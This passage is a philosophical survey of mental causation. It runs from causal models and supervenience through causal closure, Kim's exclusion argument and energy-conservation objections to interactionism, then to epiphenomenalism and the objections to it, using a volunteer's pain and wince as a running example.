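Eronen and Daniel Brooks argued in 2014 that philosophers create this problem themselves by importing the concept of supervenience into Woodward's framework. This fits Baetu's point that neuroscientists have no direct evidence for supervenience. But anyone who drops the concept still has to say how pain depends on the brain. If pain is identical to a brain state, M and P are one variable and cannot be separated. If pain can vary while the brain stays the same, some form of dualism is true.

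In *Antireductionist Interventionism*, Stern and Eva (2020) keep supervenience and ask which sets of variables a model may contain. They are replying to an earlier argument by Gebharter. Applied to the volunteer, the argument is that her brain state fixes whether she is in pain, so P screens off M from E. A model with an arrow from P to E then fits the data without an arrow from M to E, and a rule against unnecessary arrows excludes the arrow from M.

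Stern and Eva object that a missing arrow in one model doesn't prove there is no causal connection. Birth control pills can cause blood clots, but so can pregnancy, which the pills prevent. If the two effects cancelled out exactly, a model containing only pills and clots would show no connection. Adding pregnancy to the model would reveal it. A cause therefore needs to show up in only one suitable model, and pain does show up as a cause in a model that contains only M and E.

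The difficult question is whether that model is suitable. A causal model must normally include any common cause of two of its variables. P causes the wince but realizes the pain rather than causing it, so strictly speaking P is not a common cause and we may leave it out. Opponents can reply that the rule should cover common realizers too, in which case we must include P and the model no longer has an arrow from pain to the wince. Stern and Eva say they cannot settle this dispute, but they show that a non-reductive physicalist can consistently use causal models without giving up mental causes.

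They also consider a compromise, on which we may omit P only if M screens it off from E. Total cholesterol fails this test. Two people may both have a total of 200, but the one with 120 units of low-density cholesterol and 80 of high-density has a much higher risk of heart disease than the one with the opposite mixture. Whether jade passes depends on the effect. Jade comes in two chemically different forms, jadeite and nephrite, and the difference may matter to whether a piece scratches a steel nail, but it won't affect the price of a necklace if nobody in the market can tell the two apart.

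The volunteer's pain passes the test because her probability of wincing is 0.9 in both p1 and p2. It would fail if the probability were 0.95 in p1 and 0.85 in p2. Researchers could find out which is true by switching her brain between p1 and p2 while she stays in pain. This experiment would test a claim about a mental state, that her being in pain captures everything about her brain that affects her chance of wincing. Stern and Eva admit that few variables outside physics would pass perfectly.

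But passing doesn't show that pain has effects of its own, since the model on which only P causes the wince predicts the same 0.9 in both states. Counting causal arrows can't decide between the models either. In this example, M screens off P just as P screens off M, so each model needs only one arrow. We can favour P only if we have already assumed that the wince has a physical cause.

### If one brain state can go with different experiences

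Gebharter and Sekatskaya propose to weaken supervenience so that a brain state makes an experience more or less likely without fixing it. They require that some physical state realize every mental state, and that any two mental states m and m′ differ in the probability of at least one physical state p:

Pr(p | m) ≠ Pr(p | m′).

In their own example, a person has a 75% chance of being in a certain mental state in the first of four physical states, 50% in the second, 25% in the third and none in the fourth. A person in any of the first three physical states can either have or lack the mental state, so an intervention could change the mental state without changing the physical one.

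Suppose, then, that p1 brings pain only 80% of the time. Researchers put the volunteer's brain in p1 on 1,000 trials, and she feels pain on 800 of them. Whichever model is true, the probabilities of a wince are 0.9 and 0.1 as before.

| Trials with p1 | Winces if P causes E | Winces if M causes E |
|---|---|---|
| 800 with pain | 720 | 720 |
| 200 without pain | 180 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 740 |

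The models now make different predictions, but observing the 200 painless trials wouldn't be enough to decide between them, because something else, such as a lapse of attention, might have prevented both the pain and the wince. The researchers would need to toss a coin to decide whether she feels pain in each trial, while keeping her brain in p1. For 500 trials with pain and 500 without, both models predict 450 winces in the trials with pain. In the trials without pain, the first model predicts 450 winces and the second only 50. Results matching the second model would be evidence that pain has effects of its own.

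It is hard to imagine how anyone could perform this experiment, because the equipment would have to change the woman's pain without acting through the brain state that realizes it. The researchers would also have to be sure that p1 was a single state. If it included two slightly different patterns of firing, one always accompanied by pain and the other never, ordinary supervenience would be true after all. Most neuroscientists who found p1 without pain would look for such a hidden difference or blame the equipment, as they might for the 20 trials on which the scanner detected N but the woman felt nothing.

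Gebharter and Sekatskaya defend their proposal by comparing it with a change in how philosophers think about causation. Until the eighteenth century, philosophers generally thought that a cause must guarantee its effect, but many now accept causes that only make their effects more likely. Perhaps, they suggest, the concept of supervenience should be loosened in the same way. The comparison shows that the proposal makes sense, but gives us no reason to think it is true of brains. Gebharter and Sekatskaya note that Craver considered the same relation in 2017 and found it conceivable but neither well motivated nor helpful.

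The proposal also loses much of what physicalists wanted from supervenience, because it implies that two people could be physically identical while only one is in pain. Gebharter and Sekatskaya answer that this is still a kind of physicalism because everything that has mental properties is a physical thing, but many property dualists would agree with that.

If the volunteer's winces depended on her pain while her brain stayed in p1, this would also conflict with causal closure, because her brain state would not be a sufficient cause of the winces. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept that we would then have to choose between causal closure and the claim that pain has physical effects. They suggest that someone who wants to keep closure could say that mental states affect only other mental states. The volunteer's pain might then cause her annoyance, but not her wince. No experiment could confirm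 this, because her annoyance would have no effect on what she told the researchers or which button she pressed.

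## Do physical causes leave anything for mental causes to do?

No experiment can separate the volunteer's pain from the brain state on which it supervenes, so philosophers have tried to settle by argument whether pain has effects of its own. The best-known argument starts from physics. When the volunteer winces, her facial muscles contract because nerves signal them, and the nerves fire because of earlier activity in her brain. If we could trace every movement back through an unbroken chain of physical causes, her pain would seem to contribute nothing, unless it is one of those causes.

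### Causal closure

Causal closure is the thesis that there are no gaps. In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, the philosopher David Papineau (2005) formulates it as the claim that if a physical effect has a sufficient immediate cause, it has a sufficient immediate *physical* cause. Without "sufficient", the thesis would allow that the woman's brain needed help from a non-physical mind to make her wince, and without "immediate", it would allow that her brain acted on a non-physical mind, which then moved her face.

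The opening condition allows for quantum mechanics, which implies that some events, such as the decay of a particular atom at a particular moment, have no sufficient cause. Closure then says that earlier physical events fix the chances. If H is the complete physical state of the world just before a physical event P*, and M is a mental state, then

p(P* | H and M) = p(P* | H).

Once we know H, learning that the woman is in pain should not change our estimate of the chance that she will wince. This is trivially true if H already settles whether she is in pain. It could be false only if her mind could vary independently of H.

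Weak closure says that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, but it allows the effect to have a non-physical cause too. Strong closure says that physical effects have only physical causes. George Bealer (2007), who extends both versions to mental effects, thinks mental causation is possible because weak closure can be true without strong closure. Anyone who assumes strong closure and thinks pain is not physical has already ruled out pain as a cause of winces. Physics supports weak closure at most, since finding a sufficient physical cause doesn't show that there is no other cause.

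Neither version implies that everything is physical. Barbara Montero observes in *Varieties of Causal Closure* that closure limits the causes of physical events but not their effects, so a punch in the gut could put a non-physical soul in pain without violating closure.

Another problem, raised by the philosopher Carl Hempel, is what "physical" means. If it means whatever current physics describes, closure is probably false, because physicists will probably discover new kinds of cause. If it means whatever a perfect future physics will describe, nobody knows what closure means. Papineau's simplest solution is to count anything as physical if it is not essentially mental or biological. Closure then implies that we could identify a sufficient cause of the woman's wince without mentioning her mind.

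### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used closure to argue against non-reductive physicalism. As before, M is the woman's pain and P is its underlying brain state. P* is the later contraction of a muscle in her cheek.

1. Distinctness: M is not identical to P.
2. Closure: P* has a sufficient physical cause, which we can take to be P.
3. No systematic overdetermination: the effects of mental states do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
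4. Therefore, M does not cause P*.

An effect is overdetermined if it has two causes, either of which would have been enough. Papineau's example is a man struck by a bullet and a bolt of lightning at the same moment. This could happen once by chance, but if it happened to every gunshot victim, we would want to know what was coordinating the bullets with the lightning. Now suppose that M did cause P*. Since P is sufficient by itself, M could not be just a partial cause alongside it. The wince would therefore have two sufficient causes, and so would everything else that people do because of their mental states. *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* quotes Kim's 1996 rule that an event can have only one sufficient cause unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination.

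Kim thought it obvious that mental states have physical effects, so he rejected distinctness rather than conclude that pain does nothing. If M causes P*, and closure and the rule against overdetermination are true, then distinctness must be false and the pain must be physical. Chalmers and the philosopher Frank Jackson are convinced that experience is not physical, so they have instead used closure to support epiphenomenalism.

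Both arguments are valid and rely on the same claims about physics. Together, closure and the rule against overdetermination imply only that pain is physical *or* has no physical effects, so we need some other reason to choose between these. The arguments are therefore most useful as a list of claims that can't all be true, of which each position rejects one.

| Position | What it rejects |
|---|---|
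| Identity | M is distinct from P |
| Epiphenomenalism and parallelism | M causes P* |
| Interactionism | P* has a sufficient physical cause |
| Non-reductive physicalism | M and P would be separate causes of the objectionable kind |

### How closure came to be accepted

Closure is an empirical claim, and for much of the history of modern physics the evidence did not favour it. Papineau traces how the physics changed. Descartes believed that the total of each body's mass multiplied by its speed stays constant. If a mind turns a particle with a mass of 1 and a speed of 2 from east to north, the product is still 2, so the mind has broken no law. But Leibniz realized that the conserved quantity is momentum, which has a direction as well as a size, so turning the particle changes it. His physics implied closure, and because he was sure that the mind is not physical, he concluded that it does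 not act on the body.

Isaac Newton's physics again allowed for mental causes. Leibniz had thought that only collisions change how bodies move, but Newton added forces such as gravity and set no limit on how many kinds there might be. His followers proposed vital forces in living things and mental forces in thinking ones.

In 1847, Hermann von Helmholtz argued for a general law of conservation of energy. According to *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, he had sworn as a student that only ordinary physical and chemical forces act in organisms. If a vital force could suspend gravity for a moment, it could lift a stone without effort and then let it fall, making perpetual motion possible. But a mental force that obeyed strict laws could store energy and release it later, as gravity does, and many Victorians believed in "nervous energy" of this kind. The conservation of energy therefore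 excluded only mental forces that arise spontaneously.

Papineau thinks the decisive evidence came from physiology. During the twentieth century, biologists learned much about how cells work, including nerve cells, and found no sign of special forces. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), he adds that the well-known arguments for physicalism began to appear in the 1950s, once most scientists had accepted closure.

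The blog post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* describes Papineau's original account as quick and in places openly speculative. Koksvik (2006) goes further in *In Defence of Interactionism* and argues that there is no credible evidence for closure. That is too strong, since physiologists could have found vital forces and did not. But the strength of this evidence depends on whether they would have noticed a small mental influence on the brain.

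### What would a violation look like in a neuron?

A resting neuron has a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane. If incoming signals raise the voltage far enough, channels in the membrane open, charged particles called ions flow through them, and the neuron fires. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described this with an equation that amounts to

C × (rate of change of V) = I − (I_Na + I_K + I_L).

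V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current that enters from elsewhere. The terms in brackets are the currents that sodium, potassium and other ions carry out through the membrane. If a non-physical mind acted on the neuron directly, the equation would need another term that depended on what the person felt or decided and could not be traced to any physical condition at the cell. Or the mind might make the ion channels open more often than the voltage and chemistry predict.

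In a neuron with a capacitance of 100 picofarads, about 600,000 singly charged ions must move to raise the voltage by one millivolt. If the voltage rose that much without any charge moving, causal closure would be false.

Hodgkin and Huxley measured the currents in a squid's nerve fibre while holding the voltage steady. From these measurements, they calculated that when the voltage was free to change, an impulse would travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same fluctuating current into neurons in slices of rat cortex. The neurons fired at nearly the same moments each time, often to within a millisecond.

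These experiments are strong evidence that ordinary physics explains how nerve cells fire, but they don't directly test interactionism. Few interactionists would expect a mind to act on a slice of rat cortex. The squid prediction was 11% too low, presumably because the calculation was simplified, and a mind might need only a much smaller effect than that to make a neuron near its threshold fire. Nobody has accounted for every current in a neuron in someone's motor cortex while they decide to move. Closure in the human brain is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, because human neurons use the same kinds of ions and channels.

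A direct test would be very difficult, but researchers would need to match only the conditions immediately around the neuron, because in current physics influences reach a cell only through its immediate surroundings. They would not need to change the woman's mental state while keeping her whole brain the same, which is impossible. If the local conditions were the same on two sets of trials, but the neuron fired more often when she intended to move, something non-physical would probably be acting on it. If it fired equally often, that would count against interactionism but would not help us choose between identity and epiphenomenalism.

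### Does interactionism violate the conservation of energy?

Many philosophers think we can reject interactionism without such a test. They argue that a non-physical mind would have to add or remove energy to move anything in the brain, which would violate the law of conservation of energy.

The brain exchanges energy with its surroundings, so its total energy changes. Under the law of conservation of energy, the energy in any region changes only by the amount that crosses the region's boundary. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, compare this to counting the people in a room. If nobody is born or dies there, the number changes only when people enter or leave.

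In 1981, Edward Averill and B. F. Keating replied that the law of conservation of energy applies to systems on which no outside force acts. Interactionists believe that the mind exerts an outside force on the brain, so they should not expect the brain to conserve energy. Cucu and Pitts strengthen this reply with a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. Roughly, if the laws that govern a system stay the same over time, the system conserves energy. The converse also holds, so a system whose laws change over time does not conserve energy.

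A weight on a spring shows how this works. If the weight has mass m and speed v, and the spring has stiffness k and is stretched by a distance x, their energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

When a weight bounces on a spring, their total energy E stays constant as long as the spring's stiffness k does, because the weight gains exactly as much energy as the spring loses. If someone stiffens the spring while it is stretched by a distance x, E changes at the rate ½x² × (rate of change of k). A mind that acted on a brain at some times and not others would be like the person stiffening the spring. Anyone who objects that the brain would then fail to conserve energy is only restating the interactionist belief that the mind acts on the brain.

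Interactionists who give this reply can't also claim to respect the law of energy conservation. C. D. Broad suggested that the mind might only redistribute the brain's energy. Cucu and Pitts answer that the mind would still be acting at particular times and places, which breaks the symmetries on which conservation depends. They also reject the idea that the brain trades physical energy for mental energy, since nobody can say what change in a belief would balance a one-gram mass moving at two metres per second. They concede that without independent arguments for interactionism, making an exception for the brain would be as unreasonable as making one for Venus. They conclude that a good objection to interactionism has to come from studying brains.

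*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* describes a way for a non-physical cause to act without breaking the laws of physics. A fighter pilot who shoots down an enemy plane can help a bomber destroy its target without firing at the target or transferring any energy to it. Similarly, one non-physical substance might be about to stop a billiard ball when a second one prevents it. The ball would roll on exactly as physics predicts, but only because of the second substance. This shows that the laws of physics do not logically entail closure, but it gives no reason to think closure is false, because the ball would also roll on if neither substance existed.

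### Quantum interactionism

Some interactionists look to quantum mechanics for a way that minds could affect physical events. If a mind changed the probabilities of those events, closure would be false, so the proposal's predictions should differ from those of standard physics.

In 1992, the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that the mind acts at synapses, the junctions between neurons. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the synapse only sometimes releases a packet of the chemical that carries the signal across. Beck and Eccles suggested that a quantum process triggers the release, and that an intention to act makes release briefly more likely at thousands of synapses at once.

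If an intention raised a synapse's chance of releasing a packet of neurotransmitter from 25% to 30% per impulse, researchers would expect about 3,000 releases in 10,000 impulses with the intention and about 2,500 in 10,000 without it. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference. But the brain activity that accompanies an intention might alter the voltage or the calcium level at the synapse, and so cause the difference physically. Researchers would have to match all such conditions before attributing the difference to the intention itself.

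In 2021, Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen explored a different proposal, the old idea that consciousness causes quantum collapse. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being in two places, but people who measure it find only one of them. According to some interpretations, the superposition really collapses into a single state. Chalmers and McQueen used integrated information theory to measure how conscious a system is. In the simplest version of their proposal, conscious states can never be in superposition. This version fails because constant collapse would freeze a system in its present state, so nobody unconscious could ever wake up. In more complicated versions, collapse is gradual.

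Experimenters could in principle use a quantum computer to test theories in which consciousness collapses superpositions, by checking whether superpositions collapse sooner when they involve more integrated information. An identity theorist could accept a positive result, because integrated information depends on how a physical system is organized. Such a result also wouldn't show that people can steer their actions, because if collapse produces each outcome with the usual probability, consciousness makes an outcome occur without influencing which one occurs.

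### Two causes without a coincidence

Non-reductive physicalists usually accept closure. They reply to Kim that the woman's wince can have two sufficient causes, her pain and her brain state, without being like the death of the man whom the bullet and the lightning strike. In 2003, Karen Bennett proposed a test for the objectionable kind of overdetermination. Both of these statements would have to be true, and not merely because they suppose something impossible:

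- If M had occurred without P, P* would still have occurred.
- If P had occurred without M, P* would still have occurred.

The man's death passes the test for overdetermination, because either the bullet or the lightning alone would have killed him. According to non-reductive physicalists, the wince doesn't pass, because P can't occur without M. That would also explain why the two causes always occur together. Dualists can't use this reply, because they think P could occur without M, at least under different laws. Closure suggests that the woman would still wince if it did. Eugene Mills, a philosopher who defends dualism on this point, accepts that her wince would be overdetermined.

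Bennett's test removes the suspicious coincidence, but doesn't show that the pain contributes anything. Some philosophers add that M's causal powers are part of P's. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man steps on a woman's toe. He and his foot both hurt her, but they are not competing causes because his foot is part of him. This answers Kim's argument if pain is related to its brain state in a similar way. A dualist would deny that it is, and closure can't settle that disagreement.

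### The pigeon that pecks at red

Another reply is that the pain may be a better candidate for the cause than the brain state. In 1992, Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, that pecks at anything red and nothing else. She pecks at a scarlet paint chip. Scarlet is a shade of red, so the chip's being scarlet was enough to make her peck. But she would have pecked at a crimson chip too, so it seems more accurate to say that she pecked because the chip was red. Yablo concluded that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include enough to produce the effect and nothing irrelevant.

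Christian List and Peter Menzies developed a similar idea in 2009. They held that a cause must make a difference to its effect, so that the effect occurs if the cause does and would not have occurred without it. Suppose a man waves his arm because he wants a taxi. If he had not wanted one, he would not have waved. But if he had not been in the specific brain state underlying his desire, he might have had the same desire through a slightly different brain state, and he would still have waved. On this view, his desire caused the wave and the specific brain state did not. The mental cause therefore excludes the physical one, which is the reverse of Kim's argument.

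In this form, the reply seems to undermine closure, which the physicalist's argument relies on. If the desire is not physical, and it caused the wave *instead of* the brain state doing so, then the wave has no physical cause. Papineau suggests replacing closure with the claim that earlier physical conditions, together with the laws of physics, determine every physical event or its chances. Yablo's pigeon example is consistent with this claim. The claim still counts against an independent soul, because such a soul would have nothing further to determine.

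The larger problem is that proportionality favours general causes over specific ones, so it doesn't necessarily favour mental causes over physical ones. The woman winces nine times out of ten whether her brain is in p1 or p2, so p1 is too specific. But "being in p1 or p2" fits her winces as well as "being in pain" does. Papineau notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* that the temperature of a gas is more general than any particular arrangement of moving molecules but is still a physical property. A pain or a desire might likewise be a general kind of brain state, as identity theorists believe.

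Which cause is proportional also depends on the alternatives we consider. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, imagines a factory that makes paint chips only in scarlet and cyan. If a chip from that factory had not been scarlet, it would have been cyan and Sophie would not have pecked, so "scarlet" is as good an answer as "red". In the same way, if a device could switch the woman's brain only between p1 and the painless state p3, p1 would make as much difference to her winces as the pain does.

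Difference-making may also be too easy to achieve. *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence* (Kroedel, 2019) describes someone who dies after touching a power line with an aluminium ladder. If the ladder had not been opaque, it would not have been metal, and the person would have survived. The ladder's opacity therefore made a difference to the death. Kroedel accepts that the opacity was a cause, but one that explains very little.

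He also argues that pain can make a difference even if dualism is true. To decide whether the woman would have winced without her pain, we have to imagine the pain-free situation most like the real one. If the laws that connect experiences to brain states are harder to break than the laws of physics, we should imagine her with neither P nor M, and then she would not have winced. An epiphenomenalist who rejects that ranking of the laws will say she would have winced anyway. The two dualists can agree about everything that actually happens in her brain and still disagree about whether her pain caused anything.

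Kim objected that a real cause needs a physical connection to its effect, such as a transfer of energy. But as Kroedel points out, following Jonathan Schaffer, a nerve signal makes a muscle contract without supplying the energy for the contraction. The muscle's proteins are already under tension, and the signal releases calcium, which removes the molecules that block them from contracting. If we insist on a transfer, we have to deny that nerve signals cause movements.

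### Russell's doubt about causes in physics

Bertrand Russell raised a more basic difficulty in 1912. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age", because advanced physics does not divide the world into causes and effects. An astronomer can use Newton's equations to calculate the planets' positions and speeds next year from those today, or today's from next year's, and nothing in the equations marks one set as the cause of the other.

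The equations also rarely allow a small event to guarantee a later one. P does not guarantee the woman's wince, because a stray bullet could kill her before her muscles contract. To guarantee a wince one second later, we would have to specify everything within about 300,000 kilometres, the distance from which light could arrive in time to interfere. If P counts as a "sufficient cause" only because we take normal conditions for granted, as we do in everyday speech, then her pain counts as one too.

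*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* uses doubts like Russell's to question whether physics supports closure. If fundamental physics contains no causes, its success can't show that every physical effect has a physical cause. Causes would then belong to a less fundamental level of description, which includes neurons and perhaps pains. Kim could not assume that P has a better claim than M to be a cause just because P is closer to physics.

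Russell's doubt helps interactionists less. Papineau's claim about determination conflicts with their view that a non-physical mind changes what the brain does, even though the claim does not mention causes. Non-reductive physicalists can accept the claim because they think that whatever fixes the woman's brain state also fixes her pain.

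## Could the brain cause experiences that have no effects?

Some people accept that physical causes account for every movement a person makes, but cannot believe that a pain is a physical state. Epiphenomenalism lets them hold both opinions. On this view, the neural state N causes the woman's pain and also starts the chain of events that makes her wince, but the pain has no effects.

Few people adopt epiphenomenalism because they like it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* calls it a "theory of last resort". If pain is not physical and every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause (causal closure), then pain either has no physical effects or is a redundant extra cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) points out that redundancy would be little improvement. People want pain to make a difference, but a redundant cause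 makes none, and nobody could ever have evidence that it exists.

Whittenberger (2026), in *Brain-Dependent Dualism*, holds that brain processes produce mental processes, that the two are distinct, and that this is a brute fact. He does not say whether mental processes also act on the brain. If he accepts causal closure as well, he is close to epiphenomenalism. He expects a "brainscope" to prove his view, perhaps one made of billions of tiny robots that send a signal whenever a neuron fires. But a brainscope would only record N in more detail, and an identity theorist would expect the same recordings.

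### Huxley's steam whistle

The best-known statement of epiphenomenalism is the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley's *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). Huxley opened by praising the seventeenth-century discovery that some of the body's actions are mechanical, and he thought that all of them were. A frog without certain parts of its brain could not start moving by itself, but it could still hop and swim when stimulated, and Huxley assumed that it was unconscious. He also described a French soldier with a brain injury who sometimes fell into a trance. During these trances he walked about, ate, smoked and got dressed as usual, but he did not react to pins or electric shocks, and he swallowed vinegar as readily as water.

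Huxley concluded that animals, and probably people, are conscious automata, meaning that they have experiences but would behave the same way without them. In a sentence The Spectator quoted that November, he compared consciousness to "the steam-whistle which accompanies the work of a locomotive engine" without influencing its machinery.

Huxley's cases show at most that some complicated behaviour can occur without consciousness, which leaves open whether consciousness affects other behaviour. Huxley also admitted that he could not prove the soldier was unconscious. His comparison of consciousness to a steam whistle is imperfect, because a real whistle uses up steam and can startle animals. William James, who rejected the view, described it by comparing experience to a traveller's shadow, which does not affect the traveller's steps, but even a shadow cools the ground it falls on. If experiences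 have no physical effects, they are unlike anything else that physical events are known to cause.

### Mary, Vegemite and psychophysical laws

Huxley took dualism for granted. Frank Jackson argued for it in 1982 with a story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black and white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If she already knew all the physical facts, what she learns must be a non-physical fact. Anyone who accepts both this argument and closure has a strong reason to be an epiphenomenalist.

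In 1988, David Lewis used the same connection to argue against Jackson. Suppose all the physical facts are compatible with two possibilities for what Vegemite tastes like to someone. Then it makes no physical difference which possibility is true. Lewis inferred that anyone who believes in Mary's extra information is committed to a form of epiphenomenalism, even if they think tastes act on the brain. Since he thought epiphenomenalism was false, he concluded that there is no such information.

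Lewis's reasoning may prove too much. Denis Robinson pointed out in 1993 that physics describes how quarks behave, not what they are like in themselves. If two inner natures would lead to exactly the same behaviour, it makes no physical difference which of them quarks have. Either the reasoning is mistaken, or quarks have no inner nature, or the world is full of properties that have no effects.

Chalmers's version of dualism adds psychophysical laws to the laws of physics. A psychophysical law links a kind of physical state to a kind of experience, as a law might link N to pain. Let p₁ be the woman's complete physical state at one moment, p₂ her state a moment later, and m₁ what she feels at the first moment. If we ignore chance and outside influences,

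p₂ = g(p₁) and m₁ = f(p₁)

where g stands for the laws of physics and f for the psychophysical laws. Since f does not appear in the first equation, replacing it with a different f would change what she feels but not what she does or says.

It is less clear that Chalmers himself thinks experience has no effects. *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice* (Kleiner and Hartmann, 2021) quotes his 1996 statement that "physical laws already form a closed system". According to *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019), his proposal for a science of consciousness depends on this assumption. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his growing sympathy for a version of Russellian monism in which experience is part of the inner nature of physical things and so may contribute to what they do. His work with McQueen on quantum collapse would require a change to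 physics. Chalmers has defended epiphenomenalism as a view that someone could reasonably hold, while looking for ways to avoid it.

These arguments are about experiences. A belief might be a brain state with ordinary effects even if pains have no effects. But then the woman's pain can't cause her belief that she is in pain, because the pain would affect her behaviour through that belief.

A similar worry arises for people who think that every mental event is a physical event. Suppose a soprano sings the word "freedom" and shatters a window. The window breaks because the note is high and loud, whatever the word means. Likewise, the woman's pain might be a brain event that makes her wince only because of its electrical and chemical properties, not because it hurts. Philosophers call this view "property epiphenomenalism", and Kim objected that non-reductive physicalism leads to it.

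### Isn't it obvious that pain makes people wince?

Many people reject epiphenomenalism simply because they find it absurd. They have felt pain and winced thousands of times, and cannot believe that the pain did nothing to cause the wincing.

Epiphenomenalists reply that two effects of one cause can follow each other just as regularly. Storms follow a falling barometer because low air pressure causes both. If N causes both the pain and the wince, and neither has any other cause, then a wince will follow every pain. It may even be true that the woman would not have winced if she had not been in pain, just as there might have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen.

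People sometimes mistake the order of events. Someone who touches a hot stove may pull their hand away before they feel any pain, so pain is not necessary for that movement. Epiphenomenalists suggest that slower reactions work in the same way. But pulling the hand away is a spinal reflex, so it is weak evidence about why someone holds a burned hand under the tap for ten minutes.

Critics also say that if epiphenomenalism were true, people would feel like spectators of their own actions. But the brain is in a different state when someone lifts her own arm than when a doctor lifts it for her. Epiphenomenalists can say that only the first state causes the feeling of being in control.

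These replies show that experience alone does not prove that pain causes winces. They give no reason to think that it doesn't.

### Why does harm hurt?

If consciousness evolved by natural selection, it must apparently have helped animals to survive, which it could do only by affecting their behaviour. Epiphenomenalists reply that selection favoured certain neural states because of the behaviour they caused, and that experiences came with those states. In the same way, a polar bear's coat is heavy because selection favoured warm coats, although the weight does not help the bear.

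James saw a harder problem for the view that feelings have no effects, which is to explain why burns and broken bones generally hurt while eating and resting are generally pleasant, rather than the other way round. We can imagine four kinds of animal that differ in how they react to a burn and in what they feel.

| What the animal does when burned | What it feels | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
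| Pulls away | Pain | High |
| Pulls away | Pleasure | Equally high |
| Stays put | Pain | Low |
| Stays put | Pleasure | Equally low |

Natural selection explains why animals pull away from harm. But if feelings have no effects, selection cannot explain why the surviving animals have the feelings they do, because animals with different feelings would behave the same way.

The philosopher William Robinson, who has defended epiphenomenalism since the 1980s, replies by distinguishing two systems in the brain. Sensory systems respond to things such as heat and sweetness, while a reward system makes animals repeat some behaviours and avoid others. Both affect survival, so selection can make them work together. Robinson proposes that "pleasure" means whatever experience the reward system causes when it encourages an animal to continue. On that definition, the second kind of animal is impossible,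 because no feeling that goes with pulling away would count as pleasure.

This explains why the two systems agree, but James can ask his question without the word "pleasure". Why does the brain state that makes people pull away from a stove feel the way it does, rather than like eating chocolate? If Robinson says it could not have felt any other way, the connection is more than a contingent law, and his view begins to resemble physicalism. If he says it could have, the match depends on f, which selection does not influence.

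An epiphenomenalist can accept the match as a brute fact. Every theory leaves something unexplained, but this match is awkward to leave unexplained because it happens to suit living things so well.

Interactionists are not obviously better off. If feelings affect behaviour, selection will ensure that burns produce whichever feeling makes animals pull away. But if pain repels and pleasure attracts only because of a contingent law, that law could have been the reverse, and animals would then have evolved to feel pleasure when burned. To explain why burns hurt, interactionists must add that pain repels by its nature. Identity theorists must likewise explain why a state that makes animals pull away feels bad.

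### Can an epiphenomenalist know that she is in pain?

The most serious objection to epiphenomenalism is that it undermines itself. Suppose an epiphenomenalist sprains her ankle and says, "I'm in pain." By her own account, the pain did not cause her to say so. It seems she would have said it whether or not she was in pain, which would make her statement worthless as evidence. The same is true of anything she writes in defence of epiphenomenalism.

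Robinson denies that a pain must cause a person's knowledge of it. Suppose a brain state, P1, causes a woman's pain, M. P1 is followed by P2 and then by P3, which leads her to speak.

- Interactionism: P1 → M → P2 → P3 → "I'm in terrible pain"
- Epiphenomenalism: P1 → M, and separately P1 → P2 → P3 → "I'm in terrible pain"

Interactionists agree that P3 can convey knowledge of the pain, although the pain causes it only indirectly. P3 itself does not show which of the two causal chains led to it. It seems to convey this knowledge because it would not have occurred unless she had just been in pain, which is true on both views. Her statement is therefore reliable even if the pain did not produce it.

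This reply shows that a common cause can make a report reliable. A sailor can learn from a falling barometer that a storm is coming, although the storm does not cause the fall. But people trust barometers because they have compared them with storms they saw themselves. The epiphenomenalist cannot compare her reports with her pains in this way, because anything she says or writes about the comparison is another report. Her reports are accurate if the psychophysical laws hold, but she still needs a reason to believe that those laws hold.

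Another reply appeals to how children learn words for sensations. When adults say "red" around red things, a child's brain links the word to the state that red things produce in it. That state also causes a certain experience. Later, the same state makes the child say "red", so the word will go with the right kind of experience as long as the brain is working normally. This explains why people don't call a red sensation "green", but it does not show that there is any sensation, since a brain could learn to use the word in the same way without one.

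Chalmers replies that people are directly acquainted with their experiences. On his view, the woman's pain is part of her belief that she is in pain. The pain justifies the belief, so it doesn't have to cause the belief. This explains how she can know she is in pain, but it doesn't connect that knowledge to what she says, because the activity of her nerves and muscles still fully explains the sounds she makes, without any reference to her pain.

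In 2006, the philosopher Michael Pauen raised a further difficulty about memory. Suppose the woman does know what she is feeling now. To find out that N regularly occurs with pain, she must also rely on what she remembers feeling. But her memories are stored in her brain, and if the psychophysical laws had not held yesterday, her brain today would be exactly the same. She would remember a pain she never had. She therefore seems to have no evidence for the laws that epiphenomenalism depends on.

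Alexander Staudacher replied that nobody can prove they are not a brain in a vat either, and physicists do not have to rule this out before they begin work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel problem for physicalists. If pain were a neural state combined with a certain phase of the Moon, and memory depended on the neural state alone, people would remember pains from nights on which they felt none. The comparison is fair, but Pauen's problem is more pressing for epiphenomenalists, because they already believe that no pain has ever contributed to a memory.

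Knowledge of other people's pains is less of a problem. Critics object that we infer a friend's pain from its effects, such as a limp, while epiphenomenalists believe pain has no effects. Robinson replies that we can reason from causes instead. If a friend's body is built like mine and a pin hurts me, it probably hurts my friend too. This is at least as safe as reasoning from effects, because different causes can have similar effects. But this reasoning only works if the epiphenomenalist already knows about her own pains.

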